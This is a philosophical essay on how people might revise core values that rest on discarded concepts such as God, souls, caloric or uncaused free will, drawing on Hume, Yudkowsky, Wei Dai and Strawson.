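# Revising core values that rest on discarded concepts

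## How a core value can depend on a mistaken picture of the world

People sometimes base their deepest values on an idea that they later reject. A believer may hold that living well means obeying God, and then stop believing in God. Someone else may care most about the fate of an immortal soul, or about having a will that nothing causes, and then conclude that humans have no such thing. What should these people value afterwards? The question belongs partly to ethics, the study of what is worth doing and wanting, and partly to metaethics, the study of what moral judgements mean and whether anything makes them true. The question is hard for people who have lost such a belief, because the loss can cause despair or indifference, and neither mood is obviously a good guide to what the discovery implies.

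A person's *ontology* is the set of kinds of things they believe exist. It may include gods and souls, or only particles and fields. A *discarded concept* is one that a better picture of the world drops or replaces, such as caloric, the weightless fluid many eighteenth-century scientists used to explain heat. A *core value* is something a person values for its own sake. The problem arises when a person can state a core value only by using a discarded concept.

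David Hume described part of this problem in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), while attacking the old idea that reason and passion compete for control of a person. He held that people use reason to discover facts and causes, but that reason alone cannot make anyone want anything. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes, and without some such desire the total would not matter to him. A passion can therefore conflict with reason only through a judgement that accompanies it, and Hume allowed only two ways for this to happen. A person may hope for, fear or grieve over something that does not exist, or may choose a means that will not achieve the end. Hume thought that without one of these mistakes, nobody can fault a passion on rational grounds, even in a man who would rather see the world destroyed than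 have his finger scratched. He added that even when there is a mistake, it is strictly speaking the judgement that is unreasonable, not the passion.

Hume thought that such mistakes correct themselves. Once people see the error, their passions give way "without any opposition". A man who longs for a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent stops longing for it once he is convinced that it does not. That is plausible for the fruit because the man wanted a pleasant taste all along. He still wants one, so he loses interest in this fruit and looks for another. Fear often works the same way. Someone who takes a noise downstairs for a burglar calms down on finding the cat, but still cares about being safe. In each case another desire survives the discovery. Hume has much less to offer a person whose hope concerned the thing that mattered most. On his account, the hope cannot stand as it was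 because it rested on a false supposition, but he does not explain what the person should hope for instead.

Hume's readers also disagree about how much of a passion survives the loss of its object. He wrote that a passion contains no "representative quality", and that an angry man's anger no more refers to another object than his thirst or his height does. Many readers take this to mean that a passion contains no idea of its object. *The Myth of Original Existence* (*Hume Studies*, 2002) treats that reading as a myth and points out that Hume never says this. If a believer's devotion contains no idea of God, the feeling could outlast the belief unchanged and attach itself to something else. But if the idea of God is part of the devotion, losing that idea changes the devotion.

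### Why a core value does not correct itself

Philosophers usually separate means from ends by distinguishing extrinsic from intrinsic value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) describes intrinsic value as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake", and extrinsic value as any value that is not intrinsic. These definitions concern the thing valued, but a core value is a fact about a person, and people can value for its own sake something that has no intrinsic value or does not exist.

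In his essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, shows how easily people revise their wish for a means to an end. Someone wants chocolate, which a supermarket a mile away sells, so they want to drive there and therefore want their car keys. Then they hear on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate in the shop. They stop wanting the keys or the drive, and order a chocolate pizza by phone instead. The change is easy because they still want chocolate, which gives them a reason both to drop the old plan and to choose the new one.

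Yudkowsky puts the point in the notation of decision theory. Let U(O) stand for how much a person values an outcome O, and P(O | A) for the probability of that outcome if the person takes action A. The expected utility of the action is then

EU(A) = Σ U(O) × P(O | A),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes, and the person takes the action with the highest total. Suppose that a sister has pneumonia, and that her survival counts as 1 and her death as 0. With penicillin she survives with probability 0.9 and without it with probability 0.3, so the two actions score 0.9 and 0.3, and the person gives her the drug. If the person came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia and that going without it is the cure, the choice would flip. U would stay exactly as it was. The value of a means depends on P, which is the part of the formula that evidence about causes and effects can change.

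A core value is part of U, and nothing in the formula revises U. A new picture of the world can therefore make the formula fail in two ways. If a person valued outcomes only for obedience to God and now thinks there is no God, all the outcomes that can still happen score the same, and the formula ranks no action above another. If the new picture describes the world in terms that do not appear among the old outcomes, U gives no score at all. In neither case is there a further aim, like the taste for chocolate, that could determine what should replace the old object. An agent whose values presuppose a picture of the world that it has abandoned is in an *ontological crisis*. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc 2011) uses the phrase for machines but notes that human beings face such crises too.

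Real people do not have a neatly specified U. Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can print out a complete list of their own values, and that finding out which ones are core takes work and is prone to error. Someone who wants to ban guns to reduce crime may need a moment to see that they care about reducing crime for the sake of people's lives and happiness. Similarly, a believer who loses the faith might discover that obedience to God had mattered mostly for the sake of other people's welfare. That believer's position would then be much closer to the shopper's than it first seemed.

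Whether people can reason about core values at all is also an open question. A widely held view is that people can reason about how to get what they want, but not about what to want. *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning*, a 1991 Harvard dissertation, describes this view as the dominant one and argues against it. If the view were correct, a person in an ontological crisis could not reason their way to a new core value, and could only wait to see what they ended up wanting.

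### Four kinds of discovery

People can learn very different things about something they value, and a response that suits one discovery may be a bad response to another. Yudkowsky gives examples of four kinds of discovery in *Rescuing the utility function*, an essay on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles.

Something people value may turn out to consist of parts they didn't expect. For example, people care about happiness, and some of them wonder what the point of it is if it is only neurons firing. Explaining happiness this way is usually compared to explaining warmth as the disordered motion of particles, as physicists do. *Reductionism*, the view that a thing is nothing more than the simpler things it consists of, can prompt the same worry about almost anything a person might value.

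The thing a person values may not exist. For example, someone who accepts the divine command theory of morality believes that being good is the same thing as being wanted by God. That person may later conclude that there is no God.

People may value something as a single thing when it is really several. If people had valued "heat" for itself, they might have counted both the heat of a fireplace and the heat of a chilli pepper as heat. Once they learned from science that these are two different things, they would have to decide whether to go on valuing both.

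Finally, a person may have acquired the value only because of a false belief, even though nothing is wrong with the valued thing itself. Many people came to support equal rights for all human beings because they believed God had created all souls equal, and Yudkowsky notes that Christian theology seems to have helped cause the growth of anti-slavery feeling. Someone who gives up the belief about souls loses their original reason for opposing slavery but learns nothing new about slavery itself.

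The philosopher Richard Brandt thought that a rational desire is one that survives careful reflection on where it came from. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, illustrates this with someone who wants to become a stockbroker because their parents want them to have lifelong financial security. The person then learns that the parents care more about their child's happiness and don't think it requires a fortune. The desire to be a stockbroker was a desire for a means, so it should fade as fast as the longing for fruit in Hume's example. But Brandt also lists as suspect those desires that grow out of early deprivation, such as a drive to accumulate wealth in someone who grew up poor, and Piper doubts that reflection would remove them. Remembering the poverty may strengthen the drive by giving the person grounds for self-congratulation, or the drive may be so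 deep in the person's character that nothing removes it.

If Piper is right, Hume was too quick to say that passions yield without a struggle. Both are predicting how minds behave, and neither offers data. Still, a desire might outlive whatever produced it, so whether a value will survive the discovery that it rests on a mistake is a separate question from whether it should.

Some cases are hard to classify. Philosophers who agree on every fact about the causes of human choices still disagree over whether free will exists in a more limited form than people had imagined or does not exist at all.

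### Wei Dai on patching the old picture

In each of these cases, only one valued thing is called into question, and the rest of the person's outlook can remain unchanged. In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2012) raised a broader possibility. In his example, a robot finds and collects spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world treats everyday objects as basic items and includes some school physics and a rudimentary psychology of people and pets. Its goals refer to those everyday objects. A prankster then replaces the model with one based on modern particle physics, and the robot crashes because its goals refer to coins and the new model contains only particles.

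Wei Dai thinks that human beings are built more like this robot than they realise. The everyday human picture of the world contains three basic kinds of thing, oneself, other people and mere matter, and human values take these as their inputs. For example, people picture pain as a quantity that belongs to a person, but a physicist's inventory of particles, with their positions and velocities, includes no such quantity. Similarly, a person can be selfish simply by treating the item marked "self" differently from the rest, whereas a machine whose model contained only microscopic particles would first need a detailed description of which particles made up itself.

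Wei Dai argues that people who learn physics don't seize up like the robot because they never fully switch to the new picture. They keep the old one, leave their values alone, and add patches, which are rules for using the new physics in limited circumstances where it helps them predict something. Wei Dai calls this rather clever, since it spares people from deciding exactly which patterns of particles amount to pain, or to oneself. The claim is an observation rather than an experimental result, but it fits ordinary life well. One commenter on Wei Dai's post noted that learning that apples consist of atoms doesn't make them harder to eat. Wei Dai expects the patches to fail in stranger conditions, for instance if minds could exist in vast numbers of copies or merge into groups without clear boundaries. People would then have to decide what counts as a self, and they couldn't use the old picture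 to do it.

At that point, Wei Dai argues, human values are not guaranteed to survive unchanged, or at all. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness, so they would accept a translation of their values into the new picture only if some principle supported it. But evolution put the old picture together piecemeal, so there may be no principled translation. If so, feelings of emptiness and nihilism would be legitimate. Wei Dai presents this as a possibility that others dismiss too quickly, and grants that one could still call such feelings premature. Another commenter replied that there are more likely to be too many acceptable translations than too few, and that only someone who insists on a unique answer need despair. The reply has some force, though a person who hates arbitrariness will still dislike having to choose among many acceptable translations.

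Wei Dai also rejects the example most people would give, a believer's loss of faith. The LessWrong glossary entry treats it as a clear human case of ontological crisis, in which goals suddenly become obsolete and the person has to rebuild them. Wei Dai considers it a mild case at most, because a world of gods, oneself, other people and matter differs very little from the same world without the gods, while both differ enormously from a world of particles. Wei Dai is measuring the crisis by how much of the person's picture of the world changes. It seems at least as sensible to measure it by how much of what the person valued depended on the part that was lost. A third commenter imagined someone who ranked God's displeasure above every other bad thing. If that person stops believing in God, considerations that had almost never affected their choices now decide all of them.

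The choice of examples may make some proposed solutions look better than they are. The blog post *Ontological Crises* (2018) observes that writers on the subject typically pick cases in which it is fairly obvious how people would want the crisis to end. For example, hardly anyone stops wanting their children to be happy after reading about neurons, so a rule that gives the right result in that case has not yet been tested on a hard one.

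A person whose core value depends on a mistaken picture of the world has four competing options. They can keep the value and apply it to whatever its object turns out to consist of, which Yudkowsky calls a *rescue*. They can drop their *explicit moral theory*, the stated belief about what makes things good or right, and return to the *pretheoretic feeling* behind it, the emotion or intuition that came before any theory. They can give the value up, perhaps after accepting an *error theory*, the view that a whole class of judgements, such as moral ones, presupposes something false. Or they can ask what they would want after *idealised reflection*, an imagined reconsideration with full information, more arguments and better self-knowledge. *Ideal advisor theories* use this kind of reflection to define what is good for someone, and Yudkowsky's *extrapolated volition* uses it to define what is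 right. It runs into *path dependence* if the same person could end with different values depending on the order or manner of reflecting.

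## The case for keeping the value when its object turns out to be made of something else

Keeping the value demands less change than any of the other three options. Yudkowsky defends it in his essay on Arbital by comparing it with an old rule in science, that a new theory must still account for what people have already observed. Heliocentric astronomy, for example, still explained why the Sun appears to rise. He proposes a similar rule for values, that people ought not, by default, to change how much they value a thing when they find out what it consists of.

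### A species that values warmth

Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine that warmth is a core value for our species. People want the world around them to be warm, not just to feel warm in a coat, much as someone wants their friends to be happy and would not settle for a false belief that they are. Scientists then suggest that heat is disordered kinetic energy, the energy of particles moving at random. Someone tries to picture this, but however fast the imagined particles move, the picture brings no feeling of warmth, so that person rejects the theory, which the scientists later prove.

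People who value warmth can respond to the discovery that it is disordered kinetic energy with what is called the rescue. They accept that the water is still warm and that science has discovered what its warmth consists of. Others may despair and conclude that warmth was an illusion and the thing they cared about never existed, because the world contains only particles, none of which has a temperature, and hot water feels hot only because fast particles set off the nerves in a finger. On the rescue view, valuable things can have parts, so people keep the value and apply it to disordered kinetic energy. Anyone who preferred a warm summer to a cold winter still does.

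The two reactions accept the same physics, so they must differ for another reason. Part of the reason is that the physical picture of warmth stirs no emotion. Yudkowsky argues that people are born with a way of representing the world and that their emotions respond to it automatically. Warmth and colour are basic items in that representation, and nobody instinctively pictures them as having parts. The picture physics supplies is learned and abstract, and it has no built-in connection to the emotions. A person who imagines tiny billiard balls and feels nothing would feel nothing whether or not the motion they represent was valuable, so the lack of feeling is no evidence that warmth is worthless.

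Yudkowsky cites no experiments for this psychological claim, and he probably overstates it when he says that emotions attach only to the inborn picture. A doctor, for example, can feel dread on reading a single number in a blood test. On balance, though, such examples support his case, because they suggest that the coldness wears off with familiarity. His practical advice depends on a similar effect. Since people cannot rewrite their emotions, he says, they should make a habit of imagining warmth whenever they imagine the particles. The argument removes one reason for thinking that warmth isn't valuable, but it does not show that warmth is valuable.

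The despairing reaction also relies on the sentence "There is really no such thing as heat", which sounds like a scientific finding. Scientists found only that heat is not one of the basic ingredients of the universe. To get from there to despair, a person has to add that only a basic ingredient could be worth caring about, or that a universe whose physics differs from people's inborn picture deserves no warm feelings. Both are judgements about what to value, which no experiment could establish. Yudkowsky thinks the sentence about heat is really a judgement of this kind, and a strange one. The picture people are born with was never likely to match the lowest level of physics, so anyone whose values require a match will almost certainly be disappointed.

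Still, a person could hold such a judgement sincerely. Someone may have treasured the soul precisely because it had no parts, and to accept that valuable things can have parts, they would have to change a value rather than clear up a confusion. Yudkowsky, writing about moral rightness, answers that people don't start out with requirements like this. A hunter-gatherer who has never debated metaethics has no opinion on whether the feeling that an act is right must correspond to some basic property of the universe. That is plausible for hunter-gatherers, but the people most likely to suffer an ontological crisis are those who have thought about such things and picked up a requirement by doing so.

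### How close the match has to be

Heat is an easy example because anyone can follow how moving particles amount to warmth. Fast molecules bump into slow ones and speed them up, which is why heat flows from hot things to cold ones. Molecules that shake hard enough break the bonds holding them in place, which is why ice melts. The connection between heat and motion was once less obvious. In his earlier post *Heat vs. Motion* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls that Sadi Carnot worked out the principle of the most efficient possible heat engine in 1824 while treating heat as caloric fluid, even though the science of motion was already well advanced.

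Someone with Carnot's knowledge could understand "where there is heat, there is motion" in two ways. Heat and the motion of particles might be separate things connected by a law, so that fast motion produces caloric. Or they might be one thing that people had learned about twice, as astronomers had named one planet both the morning star and the evening star. The difference matters to anyone who values warmth, because on the first reading the moving particles are only a means to what they value, while on the second the moving particles are what they value.

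Matching an old concept to the right new one also takes care. A reader of the post asked whether an iron flywheel spinning at room temperature would look the same through an infrared camera as a stationary one that had absorbed the same energy from flames. Another reader answered that the heated wheel would give off more infrared light. Its added energy is spread across the many ways its atoms can move against their neighbours, whereas the spinning wheel's atoms all go round together. People who valued heat, heard that heat is motion, and decided to value motion instead would have valued the cold spinning wheel as much as the hot one.

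A commenter on Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* described the general idea behind a rescue in a way that fits the notation of decision theory. Let w be a state of the physical world, let m be the process that turns such a state into an everyday description, and let U be the value a person places on everyday descriptions. The person then already has a value for physical states:

V(w) = U(m(w)).

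On this account, the spare-change robot crashed because nobody had supplied it with m. A rescue needs an m that tracks how things are, not just how they seem. Otherwise, a person with miserable friends and a comforting delusion would score as well as someone whose friends were happy. Some possible state of the world must also make m output the valued thing. If none does, V scores every world as if it lacked that thing. The formula therefore supports another commenter on the same post, who thought that a valued thing's not being real was a far harder problem than its not being fundamental.

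A different difficulty arises when a value turns out to cover two things, like the heat of chilli peppers and fireplaces. Yudkowsky says that, by default, both physical kinds inherit the value, and people conclude that there are two sorts of valuable warm thing. But learning that the two differ may lead people to feel differently about one of them, and then it is less obvious what should inherit the value. He does not choose between these outcomes. In his example, though, people wanted the world to be warm, and a pepper does not warm the room, so they could drop the pepper without much regret. If they had valued the burning sensation, they would have had as much reason to value the pepper as the fire. They may never before have needed to decide whether they cared about the warmth or the sensation.

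### Why consistency cannot choose

Yudkowsky imagines three agents considering whether to discard heat. The first is confused. It has feelings about warmth, has learned the physics, and wants to end the tension between the two. The second is indifferent, having erased every emotion connected with warmth, and does not want those emotions back. The third feels about disordered kinetic energy the way people once felt about warmth, and it too is content to stay as it is.

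The indifferent agent finds arguments for valuing heat as pointless as a human would find arguments for valuing paperclips. The agent that values particle motion is equally unmoved by arguments for abandoning that value. Both are consistent, since neither has conflicting aims or wants different ones. So if the confused agent wants only consistency, it has no reason to prefer becoming one over the other. The fact that an indifferent agent would reject every argument for valuing heat doesn't help the confused agent choose, because it is not yet indifferent.

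Yudkowsky therefore appeals to the feelings that the confused agent still has. He suggests that neither such an agent nor an ordinary human being will find it sensible to end up valuing every possible outcome at zero. If people stop caring about warmth because it has parts, the same reason applies to music, their friends and nearly everything else they care about. They could still care about music, but they would need to explain why they apply the reason only to warmth.

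Yudkowsky adds that people are perhaps lucky to be unable to edit their own minds, because a person who comes to see indifference as the ideal still has the old feelings and may respond to an argument or snap out of it. Similarly, one commenter on Wei Dai's post was depressed for about two weeks after concluding that the universe had no meaning, then decided that they cared about things because they were built to care. The commenter said this had turned out better than what they had before. This is a single anecdote, but it illustrates how a person can go on caring after losing the belief that seemed to justify it.

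To help a confused person choose, Yudkowsky suggests asking what they would value if they had always known the facts and nobody had ever told them to panic. A child who learned about particles along with the words "hot" and "cold" would presumably grow up liking warmth and see no problem in it. He thinks a good account of moral responsibility should seem just as unremarkable to someone who grew up taking deterministic physics for granted. The test is useful because it separates the shock of a discovery from its content. It also seems to give different results for different discoveries, as it should, since a child raised without gods would not usually grow up wanting to obey one.

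However, an upbringing can make almost anything seem unremarkable. Many people who grew up surrounded by slavery saw nothing wrong with it. The test is also a little one-sided, because it excludes everyone who might have recommended despair and keeps those who might have recommended calm. A value that passes the test doesn't depend on ignorance of the facts, but people could still hold it out of habit.

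### Strawson on resentment and determinism

Moral responsibility is one of the values Yudkowsky hopes to rescue, and the British philosopher P. F. Strawson had already defended it in a different way in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature make every event inevitable, including human choices. The philosophers Strawson called pessimists held that blame and punishment would be unjustified if determinism were true. Those he called optimists replied that these practices are justified because they usefully regulate behaviour. Strawson thought the optimists had left out something vital, and that the pessimists were right to want it restored but had tried to find it in an uncaused will.

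He found it in ordinary feelings such as gratitude, resentment, forgiveness and hurt, which he called reactive attitudes. People care a great deal about what others intend towards them. If someone steps on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if they had done it out of contempt, but I would resent the contempt in a way I wouldn't resent the accident. Resentment is a response to another person's ill will or indifference. Indignation is a related feeling about ill will towards third parties, and guilt is one about a person's own conduct.

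Strawson then asked what leads people to withdraw resentment. Sometimes they learn that the injury did not express ill will, because the other person slipped, did not know, or had no alternative. At other times they see the person as unfit for ordinary adult relationships, for instance because the person is severely mentally ill or a small child. They then take what Strawson called the objective attitude toward that person, and think about how to manage, treat or train them instead of quarrelling or reasoning with them. Philosophers now call the first kind of case an excuse and the second an exemption, terms that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* credits to Gary Watson.

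Determinism would not give everyone an excuse, because it does not imply that whoever causes an injury did so in ignorance or for a good enough reason. Strawson remarked that it would take a reign of universal goodwill for everyone to have such an excuse. Determinism would not exempt everyone either, since it doesn't imply that all people live in a delusion or lack a moral sense. When people take the objective attitude toward someone, it isn't because they have decided that the person's behaviour had causes. For example, adults gradually come to hold children responsible as they grow up, but no one supposes that the children's actions are gradually ceasing to have causes.

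Strawson thought it "practically inconceivable" that belief in determinism would lead people to take the objective attitude to everybody, all the time, because they are too deeply committed to ordinary relationships for a theory to change that. He added that if people could choose whether to take that attitude, the rational choice would depend on what human life would gain or lose, not on whether determinism is true. He also noted that those who think determinism would make it rational to give up resentment have never managed to explain why it would be rational to keep resentment if determinism were false.

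Yudkowsky wants to find something in a world of causes to take over the role of free will in people's sense of responsibility. Strawson goes further and argues that no replacement is needed, because resentment was always a response to ill will, and ill will exists whether or not it has causes. If he is right, people who thought that holding others responsible depended on an uncaused will misdescribed their own practice, and physics does not undermine it.

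Critics have attacked the most important step in this argument, Strawson's claim that no self-consistent thesis could imply that everyone is abnormal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Russell replied in 1992 that even if determinism does not make everyone abnormal, it might show that normal people lack some capacity that responsibility requires. Strawson's claim seems true, but a whole species can lack a capacity without any of its members being abnormal.

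Others, including Dana Nelkin and Strawson's son Galen, have doubted that people are so firmly committed to these attitudes. Even if they are, being unable to stop doing something does not justify doing it. Pamela Hieronymi (2020), in *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals*, argues that readers who take Strawson to be relying mainly on this inability have missed his central argument. She points out that he twice accuses his opponent of a kind of contradiction, which would be an odd way to make a point about psychological limits. She traces his central argument to his view of what moral demands and moral relationships are.

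Strawson says that the general framework of attitudes neither needs nor permits outside justification, but he allows for criticism and reform within it. This responds to another worry, that his view puts each community's habits of blame beyond criticism. R. Jay Wallace has developed a similar view, on which facts about responsibility depend on people's practices, but those practices include a commitment to fairness. A community that blames people unfairly would then violate one of its own standards.

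Strawson's defence covers fewer values than Yudkowsky's rule does. It suits an attitude that nearly everyone has and whose object survives the discovery. It fits devotion to God less well, because believers do lose their faith, and their devotion was not a response to something they can still plainly see afterwards.

### Does the argument assume what it needs to prove?

Yudkowsky's rule is that people *should* keep their values, but the word "should" may have the same problem "heat" had. Many people feel that a right act is right because it has a basic property of rightness, one so compelling that any sufficiently powerful mind that knew of it would act accordingly. If physics has no place for such a property, "should" needs rescuing too. Someone who has given up on "should" has no reason to follow a rule that depends on it.

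Yudkowsky grants that one could call the argument circular but thinks one could equally call it self-consistent. People start with a confused sense of "should" and use it to judge that clarifying the notion is better than discarding it. Once they have clarified it, they reach the same judgment using the clearer notion.

He had discussed such loops in belief earlier, in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*. Suppose someone writes on a sheet of paper that everything on the sheet is true and that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. Trusting the sheet won't teach anyone about helium, because nothing connects the writing with any helium atom. A person who uses their brain to ask how far to trust it is in a better position, because they can examine its record and origins and may well find faults. They have nothing else to think with, so using it is no special failing. Strawson made a similar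 comparison in a footnote, writing that people never chose to learn from past experience and could not give it up, yet they can criticise and refine how they do it.

The comparison with belief supports Yudkowsky's argument only up to a point. Someone with a hopeless method of prediction keeps getting things wrong, and Yudkowsky argues that natural selection would have eliminated brains that reasoned that way. Values aren't tested like this. An agent indifferent to warmth can predict the weather as well as one that loves it, and can approve of its own indifference just as consistently. Natural selection did favour some values over others, but they were the ones that helped people's ancestors to reproduce, and Wei Dai points out that evolution was not an especially benevolent or farsighted designer. So the reply shows that the argument is coherent, but it gives a person who has truly stopped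 caring no reason to start again. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that it does, since he is addressing people who still care and wonder whether they are entitled to.

### Is it wishful thinking?

People who have just lost what they valued most have a strong motive to decide that it was really something they still have. A sceptic may suspect that this motive is behind every attempt to save a value by reinterpreting its object.

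Someone who still values warmth after learning that heat is the vibration of particles is not thinking wishfully. Wishful thinking means believing something because one would like it to be true, and this person believes the same things about the particles as someone who despairs at the discovery. Nor is this person accepting vibrating particles as a substitute for real heat, because hot water warms people's hands and melts their ice just as it did before anyone knew how.

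Yudkowsky also accepts that some things can't be kept. *Explaining vs. Explaining Away*, another of his posts from 2008, discusses John Keats's complaint in the poem *Lamia* (1819) that science would "unweave a rainbow" and empty the mines of gnomes. Science explained the rainbow, which still exists. It also explained why people believed in gnomes, but it found no gnomes, and anyone who was fond of them has to accept that they never existed. Because the method can lead to this conclusion, it is not simply a way of avoiding bad news. But Yudkowsky leans towards keeping things where he can. He suggests that if something is real in any way at all, reductionists ought to explain how it exists. A determined reductionist could use this principle to keep even the gnomes, by claiming that they were really the creaking of the pit props.

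The suspicion is harder to dismiss when nobody can yet see the match. People can follow how shaking molecules amount to heat, but no one can follow in the same way how firing neurons amount to happiness. Yudkowsky concedes that when a match is hard to picture, telling oneself to see warmth in it would feel more like self-deception. He holds that the same argument still applies, but at that stage a person is trusting that a match will turn up. In the LessWrong discussion *Which values are stable under ontology*, the opening post suggested that happiness might not make much sense as a concept once people fully understood minds. A commenter answered that happiness is unlike the Tooth Fairy because it is an honest part of useful models of human beings. This is a good reason to think that the word refers to something, but a weaker reason to think that it refers to what people had valued.

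Another participant in that discussion argued that people did not stop valuing one another when they learned that humans are collections of atoms rather than immortal souls, and concluded that real values survive any such change. Someone replied that the medieval believers had never changed their minds. They died, and later generations with a different concept of a human being took their place. If so, the people who say the value survived intact grew up with the new version of it. A medieval Christian might have recognised modern concern for human welfare as the same value, or might have thought it a poor substitute for the care of souls.

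## The case for discarding the theory and going back to the feeling behind it

People who find a new object for an old value may carry over the mistake that shaped it. Suppose a medieval Christian cared about other people, believed they had immortal souls, and concluded that the state of those souls was what mattered. A descendant who no longer believes in souls could look for the most soul-like thing in the human body and care about that, but it would seem more sensible to go back to caring about people. Yudkowsky allows for this in his essay on Arbital, where he wants his rule about keeping values to protect the feelings people have before they adopt any theory. The theories they later build are open to correction like any other belief.

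### Caloric fluid

He returns to the species that values warmth. Suppose its scientists once explained heat as a fluid called caloric, and people concluded that caloric was the good thing about a warm room. They had a wordless liking for warmth, a false belief about its cause, and an explicit moral theory about the fluid. Scientists later discovered that heat is disordered kinetic energy and that caloric does not exist.

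Anyone determined to save the moral theory must look for whatever most resembles caloric. Yudkowsky offers electricity as a possible candidate, and eighteenth-century scientists did picture it, too, as a weightless fluid that passed between bodies. But a person who transferred their affection to electricity would have reason to prefer a freezing room with a charged battery in it to a hot bath. People had cared about caloric because they thought it made baths hot, not because it fit a particular description.

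Giving up on warmth altogether would be just as odd, since the bath is still hot. Yudkowsky describes a third course, "rewind and rescue", in which people go back to the last point before their error. They liked warmth, then adopted a false model of it, then developed feelings about the model, and finally built a moral theory on those feelings. They can discard everything after the liking and attach the liking to disordered kinetic energy.

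Yudkowsky counts the steps to be undone as mistakes because people who knew the facts would not have taken them. That is a judgement about what people would want if they were better informed, so he is using a form of idealised reflection. He uses very little of it here, because people need only imagine that they understood one piece of physics correctly.

### After divine command theory

Someone who believed that goodness is whatever God wants, and then concludes that there is no God, has the same three choices. They can despair that nothing will ever take God's place. They can save the theory by finding whatever comes closest to a God and treating its wishes as the standard of goodness. Or they can drop the theory, go back to the feelings they had before they began reasoning about God's will, and work out what those feelings apply to in a world without God.

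As with warmth, each response is consistent, so Yudkowsky again addresses someone who is still undecided. He expects that person to prefer either of the other responses to despair, and to choose going back to the original feeling over finding a substitute, because going back requires less adjustment. The believer had obeyed a being who supposedly made the world, knew everything and could not be wrong. The nearest real substitute might be a government or a revered teacher, and treating their wishes as the definition of goodness would preserve little of what had made the theory convincing. But someone who felt that cruelty was terrible, and explained this by saying that God forbids it, can still feel this out of concern for the victim.

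Other religious feelings are harder to redirect toward something real. Gratitude for being alive is normally gratitude to someone, and a person can hardly feel forgiven if there was no one to offend. Yudkowsky does not discuss such feelings, and the advice to go back to the feeling behind the theory is of little use for them. A former believer who has dropped the theory still has to decide what to do with a feeling toward someone who does not exist.

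### Aliens who cannot go back and a libertarian who need not

A person can go back to the feeling behind a theory only if the feeling came first. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who grow up taking orders from a Hive Queen. They sense, without ever having reasoned about it, that she knows everything and that whatever she commands is right. One day they begin to suspect that she doesn't know everything. Their position resembles the believer's, but their obedience to the Queen is inborn. They didn't adopt it as a theory to explain an earlier feeling, so they have no such feeling to return to.

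These aliens must either abandon the feeling or find whatever fits it best. They might decide that a command is valid if it comes from a Queen who knows a great deal. Or they might try to build a superintelligent Queen who knows as much as possible, which would feel closer to what they had always wanted. The believer could have dropped the theory, so a substitute seemed a poor choice. The aliens have no theory to drop, so a substitute is the smallest change they can make. Yudkowsky remarks that such aliens would more likely just ask the Queen what to do.

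He thinks people are in a similar position with some of their inborn feelings. For example, they sense that free will matters to moral responsibility, yet it seems impossible to define free will coherently. Since they didn't arrive at that sense by reasoning, they have no reasoning to retrace.

Yudkowsky's other character, Alice, could go back to the feeling behind her theory but has little reason to. She believes that ownership can pass only by consent, and that breaking this rule denies people the just rewards of their effort. She built the theory from an ordinary sense of owning and deserving things, and from true facts her libertarian parents told her, such as that East Germany did worse economically than West Germany. She never thought that God had assigned an owner to every object at the dawn of time. Then it strikes her that property consists of atoms, and that her own body constantly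 exchanges oxygen and carbon dioxide with the publicly owned atmosphere, and she wonders whether anyone can own an atom.

Alice could give up on ownership, or go back to her bare sense of owning and deserving and start again. She could also keep the whole theory and say that of course people can own atoms, that she owns a changing collection of them, and that she won't worry about each breath. That hardly stretches the theory. Unlike the believer, Alice did not, as far as she can tell, reach her theory through a false belief about what exists. Yudkowsky takes no position on whether her theory is correct, but he notes that years of believing it have influenced her present intuitions, so they aren't an independent check on whether to keep it.

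### How much to undo

Most real moral theories have a more mixed history than either Alice's or the believer's. Yudkowsky considers three rules for them. People might keep every explicit theory they can without an enormous stretch. They might distrust any theory that came from fragile reasoning, even if it would be easy to keep. Or they might go back to the feelings every time. He has in mind instructions for a superintelligent machine that must work out what somebody really wants, but a person revising their own outlook faces the same choice. He doesn't choose between the rules, and some of the arguments he sets out are better than others.

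One argument for keeping theories is that a revision should leave people's outlooks as familiar to them as possible, except where it corrects a definite error. Suppose Alice had also believed in a basic, irreducible property of rightness and has now stopped. All her moral theories used the word "should". If that were enough to condemn them, she would have to discard them all, including those with nothing else wrong with them. It seems better to repair the word's meaning and keep the theories. Still, if she used to dismiss arguments against private property because she thought it was irreducibly right, she now has a reason to listen to them.

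Yudkowsky also appeals to what it means to help someone. If Alice had made no factual error, and an adviser discarded her cherished theories and tried to grow new ones from her emotions, she would probably not feel helped. This argument is convincing for Alice but less useful for people who did make a factual error. A believer about to lose their faith might not feel helped either, but might feel differently ten years later, and an adviser would have to decide which opinion counted.

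On the other side, Yudkowsky argues that people are very bad at building moral theories. He thinks the great majority of current theories are incoherent, evil or both, and that people often choose a principle because it seems to express support for a group they admire. He gives no count, and it is hard to see how anyone could make one. Even if he is right about the theories, it isn't clear that feelings are a better guide. Loyalty to one's own side is a feeling, so someone who discarded a partisan principle but kept the loyalty would soon adopt another.

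Always going back to the feeling is hardest to defend when a good value began in error. People are not born believing that all thinking beings should have rights, and if Yudkowsky is right that theology contributed to the opposition to slavery, humanity reached that belief partly through a belief about souls. He cites no historian for this, and it cannot be the whole story, because slaveholders quoted the Bible too. But the philosophical difficulty would remain even if only one person had ever come to oppose slavery through a belief about souls.

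An abolitionist might have reasoned that God loves every soul equally and that therefore no one may own another person. Going back to the feeling behind this theory, if done strictly, means discarding the premise and everything the abolitionist drew from it. That might leave sympathy for people nearby and much indifference to strangers, which would not necessarily lead to abolition again. Yudkowsky compares throwing out such theories to throwing out human brains and rerunning natural selection to get new emotions. He thinks either is unlikely to produce anything people would now call good.

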